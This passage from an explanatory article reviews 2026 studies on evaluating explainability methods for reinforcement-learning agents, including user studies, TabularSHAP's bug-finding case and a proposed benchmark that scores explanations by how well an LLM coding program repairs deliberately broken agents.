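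The method needs the agent's training data and a model trained alongside the agent. Its predictions may be poor in situations very different from those in the training data.

### User studies from 2026

Recent studies with people have been small or have given mixed results. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026), 38 people cooked with an agent in Overcooked. One of the agent's networks picks a subtask, such as fetching an onion, and another carries it out. Participants received either no explanation or messages about the current subtask, as text or speech.

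The messages came directly from the agent's decisions, so they were about as faithful as an explanation can be. But they made no significant difference to the team's performance. Most participants were experienced gamers, who may have needed less help. Hearing the messages spoken made people feel less of a bond with the agent, but reading them did not. Fernandes and Sardinha suspect that speech makes people expect a real partner, whereas this agent can drop its subtask at the next step.

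Zhang and colleagues tested their causal graphs by asking eight experienced players of strategy games to predict what would happen a few steps later. The players were right in all eight cases with a graph and in four of eight without one, where they saw an importance score for each feature and could look back at earlier states. Zhang and colleagues call the results exploratory because the study was too small for statistical comparisons.

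*ReShap* (2026) gives people a readable policy and asks them to work out the agent's next action from it. This tests whether people can follow the readable policy, but not whether that policy matches the original agent. In a second task, people watch clips of both policies and rate how much they trust each one, but these ratings alone can't show whether the trust is deserved.

### The case for tests without people

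Xiong and colleagues prefer automatic tests because studies with people are slow and expensive, and their results depend on the participants' skill. They also worry that persuasive explanations will do well in such studies, since people tend to favour simple ones. Towers and colleagues' results support part of this argument, because their participants rated the next-action sentences highly but learned almost nothing from them. This is a reason to stop relying on ratings, but not much of a reason to stop measuring what people can do.

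Xiong and colleagues use a practical example to argue for their method, TabularSHAP. Engineers at NetEase, a games company, wanted to know why a trained character in a fighting game attacked twice before using a special move. TabularSHAP indicated that the game had marked the move as unavailable, and the engineers traced this to a programming error. When they fixed it, the character learned the correct sequence. One success doesn't show how often the method helps, but it is evidence of practical usefulness, which a fidelity score cannot provide.

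Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, propose to measure this kind of success automatically. They would give a broken agent and an explanation method to a coding program based on a language model, let it use the method as often as it likes within a budget, and score the repaired agent:

score = (return after repair − return when broken) / (return without the fault − return when broken)

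The main score is always between 0 and 1. If the broken agent earns 2, the sound agent earns 10 and the repaired agent earns 8, the score is 0.75.

One planned fault is a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99, used to train an agent in a 6×6 grid with large treasures worth 10 and small ones worth 1. If a large treasure is three steps further away than a small one, the extra discount reduces its value from 10 to 0.27, so the agent takes the small one. Someone watching might think the agent had been trained to prefer small treasures. An explanation that separated near rewards from distant ones could point to the real fault.

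Rachum and colleagues have not yet run the benchmark. They predict that at least one explanation method will make repairs worse by drawing attention to something true that did not cause the fault. Some evidence suggests that explanations can help people find faults. In a 2021 study by Olson and colleagues, which Rachum and colleagues cite, non-experts examined a Space Invaders agent that could not see its own ship. The share who identified the flaw rose from 57% to 90% after they saw altered game states that would have changed the agent's action.

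The researchers acknowledge that a language model reads explanations differently from a person, and plan to compare its verdicts with those of about 12 programmers. The coding program also has the agent's weights and training code, so it might detect that the discount factor is wrong without any explanation. They will therefore subtract the score it achieves without an explanation method from the score it achieves with one.
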